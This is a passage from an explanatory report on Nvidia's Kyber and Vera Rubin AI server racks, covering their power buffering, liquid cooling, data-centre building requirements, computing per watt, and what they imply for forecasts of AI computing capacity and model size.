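Capacitors can smooth out the fastest changes in power draw. They charge when the GPUs pause and release the energy when work resumes, so the draw from the grid stays level or changes gradually. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin NVL72 stores 400 joules per GPU, six times as much as earlier racks, and that the GPUs monitor the capacitors' charge and adjust to it. It claims this cuts peak current by up to 25% and removes the need for large battery packs to absorb the swings.

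The storage for 72 GPUs holds 28,800 joules, which would run a 225-kilowatt rack for about an eighth of a second or cover a 25% swing in power for half a second. That is enough for the short pauses in training, but not for long ones or a power cut. A Kyber rack with the same storage per GPU would hold twice as much, but Nvidia's figures are only for the Vera Rubin rack.

Batteries cover the longer gaps, from seconds to minutes, until generators or another supply can take over. Delta's 110-kilowatt power shelves each include 80 kilowatts of battery backup, according to Bontigui and colleagues. Six shelves can supply 660 kilowatts from the grid but only 480 from their batteries. The batteries would keep a 450-kilowatt Kyber running through an outage, but a 600-kilowatt one would have to slow down or draw on other batteries. Capacitors also take up space that batteries could use. In an earlier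 design from Meta, filling half the battery slots with capacitors cut the cabinet's capacity from 800 kilowatts to about 400.

### Carrying the heat away

Almost all the electricity that enters the rack turns into heat. The flow of coolant needed to remove it depends on how much heat the coolant can hold and how far its temperature may rise. A kilogram of water absorbs about 4,190 joules for each degree, so with a rise of 10 degrees Celsius:

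600,000 W ÷ (4,190 J/kg·°C × 10°C) ≈ 14.3 kg/s, or about 860 liters a minute

Air holds far less heat than water for its volume. Even if the air warmed by 15 degrees Celsius as it passed through the rack, removing 600 kilowatts would take about 33 cubic meters of air a second. That air would have to move through the front of a typical rack at about 90 kilometers an hour.

Kyber therefore has no fans. Vera Rubin trays are also fully liquid-cooled, whereas Blackwell trays still lose about 15% of their heat to air. Chu and colleagues describe how the cooling works in the Vera Rubin trays. Coolant enters the tray through a quick-disconnect fitting, and a manifold divides it among cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips. Fine channels inside each plate give the liquid more surface to absorb heat from. For Rubin, Nvidia narrowed the channel spacing from 150 to 100 micrometers.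 The warmed coolant collects in the manifold and leaves through a second fitting.

The coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit, which pumps it around the racks and passes its heat to the building's separate water circuit. Keeping the circuits apart protects the narrow channels from dirt in the building's water. Delta has shown a unit that runs on 800 volts DC and can remove 2.4 megawatts of heat, enough for four 600-kilowatt racks with no spare capacity.

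Nvidia designs its racks to accept coolant at 45°C, which the distribution unit can produce from building water at 41°C. In many climates, outside air can cool the water to that temperature, so operators can use dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, and run power-intensive refrigeration compressors less often or not at all. Nvidia claims this saves enough electricity to run up to 10% more Vera Rubin racks in the same building.

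The coolant circulates in a closed loop at 860 liters a minute, and Nvidia says it can last up to ten years. A data center consumes water mainly when it evaporates some to carry off heat outdoors. Removing all 600 kilowatts by evaporation would use about 15 liters a minute, or some 21,000 liters a day. Dry coolers avoid this water use but need power for their fans, and on very hot days the operator may have to choose between running compressors and evaporating water.

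If the pumps stop, the GPUs would have to cut their power or shut down within seconds. In a rack holding 100 liters of coolant, for example, 600 kilowatts would warm the liquid by about 1.4°C a second on average, and faster in the cold plates, which sit against the chips. Operators therefore need spare pumps, and those pumps need backup power as much as the GPUs do. Most cooling equipment still runs on AC, so the batteries on the 800-volt DC line cannot power it without an inverter.

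A leak can also stop the flow, and coolant that reaches live parts can cause a short circuit, which at 800 volts may start an arc. Nvidia's current racks include trays to catch leaks. Wear is another concern at high flow rates. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center business, told DCD that even the coolant's speed around a bend matters because the flow abrades the pipe.

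## What does the rack change for data centers and for forecasts of AI computing?

A site full of 600-kilowatt racks uses no more electricity than a site full of 120-kilowatt racks with the same grid connection, because it has fewer racks. Kyber's density therefore changes the building, but total computing still depends on the site's power supply and how much computing each watt provides.

### One gigawatt of racks

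A site with one gigawatt of IT power, meaning the power available to the computing hardware, also needs power for cooling and to cover electrical losses. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI usually assumes that a whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power at peak, so this one would need a grid connection of 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts.

A site with 1 gigawatt of power for its racks could run about 1,670 Kyber racks at 600 kilowatts each, with 240,000 GPUs. Under the March 2025 specification, they would deliver 25,000 exaflops of FP4. The same site could run about 8,330 Blackwell racks at 120 kilowatts each, with 600,000 GPUs. The Kyber site would have fewer GPUs because each one has four dies and uses about 4.2 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the rack, compared with 1.7 kilowatts for a Blackwell GPU. It would also have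 fewer dies, 960,000 instead of 1.2 million.

Sites of this size already exist. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, enough for about 1,580 Kyber racks at 600 kilowatts each. By November, Epoch AI ranked it second to the 1,037-megawatt New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

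Even with a sidecar next to every rack, the Kyber site needs about 3,300 cabinets, well under half as many as the Blackwell site. But its transformers, generators and outdoor coolers still have to handle a gigawatt, so they take up about as much room as they do at the Blackwell site.

### Which buildings could take Kyber?

In March 2025, DCD judged that the vast majority of data centers could not support 600 kilowatts a rack. Many were still moving from racks of less than 10 kilowatts to Blackwell's 120. An older hall with 200 racks at 10 kilowatts each has 2 megawatts, which three Kyber racks would nearly use up. To install more, the operator would need new power lines, coolant pipes and outdoor cooling equipment, so a new building may make more sense.

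A hall designed for Blackwell is a better candidate. With 12 megawatts, it could hold 100 Blackwell racks or 20 Kyber racks, and the total heat would be the same. Its main pipes and pumps would need about 18% more capacity for Kyber, because Kyber sends all its heat into the liquid, while Blackwell sends only about 85%.

The larger changes are at each rack. A 600-kilowatt Kyber rack needs 860 liters of coolant a minute, compared with about 150 for a Blackwell rack. At 415 volts AC, the current in each of the three supply wires rises from about 170 amps to 835. The operator would have to replace the branch pipes, breakers and overhead conductors, or combine several of the old ones for each rack. The hall would have enough space, because the 20 racks and their sidecars would take up only 40 of its 100 rack positions.

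The rack might be too heavy for the floors of some data centers. Nvidia says a Vera Rubin NVL72 weighs roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1,800 kilograms. On a base of 0.6 by 1.2 meters, that is about 2,500 kilograms per square meter. Kyber will probably be heavier, since Huang counted 2.5 million parts in the 2025 design, compared with 1.3 million in the Vera Rubin rack. Many older halls have raised floors, made of tiles on metal legs, which may need reinforcement. A concrete slab at ground level can carry more, but the route from the loading dock also has to bear the weight.

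Bontigui and colleagues estimate that each power cabinet would cost $400,000 to $500,000. At that price, 1,670 cabinets would cost about $670 million to $830 million, not including work on floors or pipes.

Nvidia promises that its Oberon-type racks will fit into halls already designed for liquid cooling, because successive models share the same power, cooling and mechanical limits. Kyber cannot keep to those limits because, at the very least, it needs 800-volt power.

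### Building for a rack that may come late

Suppose an operator designs a 60-megawatt hall in 2026 for 100 Kyber racks at 600 kilowatts each, with 200 positions for the racks and their sidecars. If each rack draws only 450 kilowatts, the full hall will use 45 megawatts and leave 15 megawatts unused. Lockwood raises the possibility of a 300-kilowatt rack in technical notes on the 2026 design, and at that draw half the hall's power would be unused.

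A delay would cause a similar problem. The operator could install 225-kilowatt Vera Rubin racks instead, and 60 megawatts could power 266 of them. But the hall has only 200 positions, so even if sidecars took up none of them, the racks would use only 45 megawatts.

The opposite mistake is to build an ordinary hall whose floor and pipes cannot support Kyber. The safest design is probably a strong floor, large main pipes with capped connections, and more space than Kyber needs. The operator can then wait until the rack is available to buy sidecars and branch pipes. Extra floor space costs much less than idle power when electricity is scarce.

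Many operators will face this choice. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin (2,263 megawatts) and Meta's Hyperion (1,632 megawatts), which are among the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, are due for completion in 2028, when the first Kyber racks may appear. Their builders may have to choose the layout before they can test a production rack.

Nvidia's early notice helps operators secure land and electricity, which they can use for any rack. It is less useful for equipment that fits only one rack, because that rack's power and release date may still change.

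### Computing per watt

Nvidia's claimed fourteenfold gain over the GB300 NVL72, reported by Data Center Dynamics, is for a whole rack. The 2025 NVL576 was to use five times as much power, so the gain per watt is 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8. If a Blackwell rack draws 140 kilowatts, the gain per watt is about 3.3. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov (2026), uses 140 kilowatts for the GB200 version.

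The table applies the same calculation to the newer racks. Dividing Nvidia's 15 exaflops by 14 gives a GB300 speed of about 1.1 exaflops. This agrees with HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, which lists the first Rubin rack at 3.6 exaflops, 3.3 times the speed of the GB300.

| Rack | FP4 exaflops | Power (kW) | FP4 exaflops per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 1.07 | 120–140 | 7,700–8,900 |
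| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3.6 | 180–225 | 16,000–20,000 |
| 2025 NVL576 | 15 | 600 | 25,000 |
| Kyber NVL144, two dies per GPU | 7.2 | 360–450 | 16,000–20,000 |

The ordinary Vera Rubin rack already provides roughly twice as much computing per watt as the GB300. Kyber with two-die GPUs has the same range of computing per watt, because its speed and its estimated power are both double those of a Vera Rubin rack.

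Rubin and the original Rubin Ultra both provide 25 petaflops per die, so the 2025 NVL576 looks more efficient than Vera Rubin only because its power works out lower, at 1.04 kilowatts per die compared with 1.25 to 1.56. The 2025 figure predates Nvidia's increases in GPU power. Unless the final Rubin Ultra dies are more efficient than Rubin's, the efficiency gain over Blackwell will probably be closer to twofold than threefold.

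Operators can also trade speed for efficiency. Nvidia says that running racks below their maximum power lets the same power supply support up to 30% more GPUs. That is close to the 28% difference between Rubin's 1,800-watt and 2,300-watt settings.

Peak FP4 speed can overstate the gain on real work. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the GPUs must read the model's data from memory again for each step. They often spend more time reading than calculating. By Nesov's figures, the memory in a GB300 rack can supply about 576 terabytes a second. The 2025 NVL576 was to reach 4,600, which is eight times as much per rack but only 1.6 to 1.9 times as much per watt. Some work also needs more precision than FP4, and for FP8 Nvidia promised only a third of the rack's FP4 speed.

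But peak speed can also understate the gain. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). A model that runs poorly on the older rack could gain that much, but such a gain is unlikely to be typical. SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's claims with several baselines and found a smaller lead over some of them. The early measurements came from the cloud company CoreWeave, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

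*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that capacity for running AI agents across the industry grew nearly twice as much as peak 8-bit computing, which rose 2.6 times. Forecasts of how much work AI systems can do therefore need to account for measured performance as well as peak speed.

### What forecasts take from Rubin Ultra

A forecaster can estimate future AI computing by multiplying available power by computing per watt, or the number of chips by the speed of each. Rubin Ultra affects computing per watt, when new capacity arrives and the size of the largest NVLink domain. It has little effect on how much power operators have contracted or how many dies factories can make.

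Those other inputs are also uncertain. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 megawatts. The institute expects operators to build half of them, and half of those to reach their planned power, so only about 25% of the planned total would ever be in use. A forecaster who counted all the planned power would overestimate the total fourfold, a larger error than any in the table above.

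The switch from four dies per GPU to two affects a forecast of computing power only if the forecaster counts GPUs. A million Rubin Ultra dies make 250,000 four-die GPUs at 100 petaflops each or 500,000 two-die GPUs at 50, and both add up to 25,000 exaflops. But a forecaster who counts two-die GPUs and still assumes 100 petaflops for each would get twice the correct total.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth did not depend on Rubin or Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July 2026. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion the following quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

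Companies other than Nvidia also contribute to the growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chip models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Rubin Ultra could matter more for whether this pace can continue. If computing per watt doubles in a year, as it roughly does when buyers move from Blackwell to Rubin, sales of computing power can grow 2.5-fold while the electricity needed for each quarter's new chips grows only 1.25-fold. In a year without that gain, the electricity would also have to grow 2.5-fold. If Rubin Ultra is no more efficient than Rubin, Nvidia's customers could face such a year before Feynman ships in volume.

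### Why larger models benefit from a larger domain

A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, must fit in the GPUs' memory while it answers queries. In FP4 each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 40 trillion parameters needs 20 terabytes. That memory must also hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress. If the cache takes another 20 terabytes, the total is 40 terabytes. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has about 20.7 terabytes of HBM, so the operator needs two racks.

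The model can be divided by putting the first half of its layers in one rack and the second half in the other, so that each conversation passes through the racks in turn. Nesov calculates that a Rubin GPU takes about 13 milliseconds to read its whole memory. Half of each rack's memory holds parameters, which the GPUs read in full on every pass. The other half holds the cache, but only half the conversations are in that rack at any moment, so the GPUs read only half of it. They therefore read 75% of each rack's memory, which takes about 9.75 milliseconds per rack, or 19.5 for both.

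If the same 144 GPUs were in one domain, they could all read their memory at once and finish in 13 milliseconds. Every conversation would run 1.5 times as fast, and the GPUs would produce 1.5 times as many tokens in total. This estimate leaves out the time for calculation and for sending data between GPUs.

Each pass takes longer as racks are added. With *N* racks filled in this way, it takes (*N* + 1) ÷ 2 times as long as one full reading of memory. Nesov sets a limit of 37.5 milliseconds per pass, which allows 80 tokens a second if each pass yields three tokens. Four Vera Rubin racks take 32.5 milliseconds and can hold a model of about 83 trillion parameters. Four Kyber racks with two-die GPUs would take a similar time and could hold about 220 trillion, assuming 384 gigabytes of HBM per GPU.

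Nesov expects the largest models to grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028, with Kyber racks serving them. On Vera Rubin racks, a 240-trillion-parameter model would need 12 racks and take about 85 milliseconds per pass, more than twice the limit. The parameter counts are speculative because the leading AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their models.

Domain size is also a less strict limit than this calculation suggests. A reader replying to Nesov in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated its V3 model's answers on groups of 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers. Operators can place such a model's "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the tokens, on different servers. Nesov accepts that this can work but doubts that it would stay fast and cheap for models of several hundred trillion parameters.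 Nesov had earlier argued that the NVL576 would help less than the move from eight-GPU servers to the NVL72, which was already about large enough for the models that companies could train on Blackwell.

In the same *Shortform* thread, Nesov forecast that most NVL576 capacity would not be complete until 2029, or perhaps late 2028. The post appears to date from late 2025, since Nesov calls Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 the largest current flagship models. He describes an NVL576 with 150 terabytes of HBM in a single rack, so he is referring to the 2025 NVL576.

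Nesov based the date on the GB200 NVL72, which came out in 2024 but reached gigawatt scale only in 2026, because producing and installing so much equipment takes time. If Kyber launches in late 2028 and takes as long to reach that scale, most of its capacity would arrive around late 2030. Kyber would also be smaller than Nesov assumed, with at most about 55 terabytes of HBM if the reports of two-die GPUs are right.

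### If the chip arrives before the rack

If Rubin Ultra ships in Oberon racks in 2027 and Kyber follows in 2028, much of the expected gain per watt could arrive on time, judging from the figures above, but the larger domain would not arrive until 2028. The gain comes mostly from the dies, which Nvidia can put in either rack. Kyber's 800-volt supply would add only about 3% to the power that reaches the chips, by Bontigui and colleagues' estimates.

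Forecasts of total computing power would then change very little, but forecasts of the largest model that companies can serve quickly on Nvidia hardware would move back by a year or more. The delay would matter less to Google and Anthropic, which can use Google's Ironwood TPUs. By Nesov's figures, even the smallest Ironwood group, with 256 chips, has 50 terabytes of memory in one domain, about as much as Kyber with two-die GPUs. OpenAI and others that rely more on Nvidia would have to wait or split their models across more racks.

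There are several reasons to doubt this scenario. Most of the gain over Blackwell may come from the ordinary Rubin GPU, leaving little for Rubin Ultra to add in 2027. Domain size also affects efficiency on real work. In the 40-trillion-parameter example, splitting the GPUs between two racks cuts their output by a third and may not save much power. Oberon's 54-volt busbar can also carry only about 270 kilowatts, so Nvidia might have to limit a higher-power chip or supply the rack with 800 volts.

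The chip itself could also be late, for example because of the HBM shortage. Operators would then probably fill their sites with Vera Rubin racks. If Rubin Ultra only matches Rubin's efficiency, they would lose almost no computing power. If it reaches the 25,000 exaflops per gigawatt implied in 2025, each gigawatt of Vera Rubin would provide 20% to 36% less computing power than a gigawatt of Rubin Ultra.
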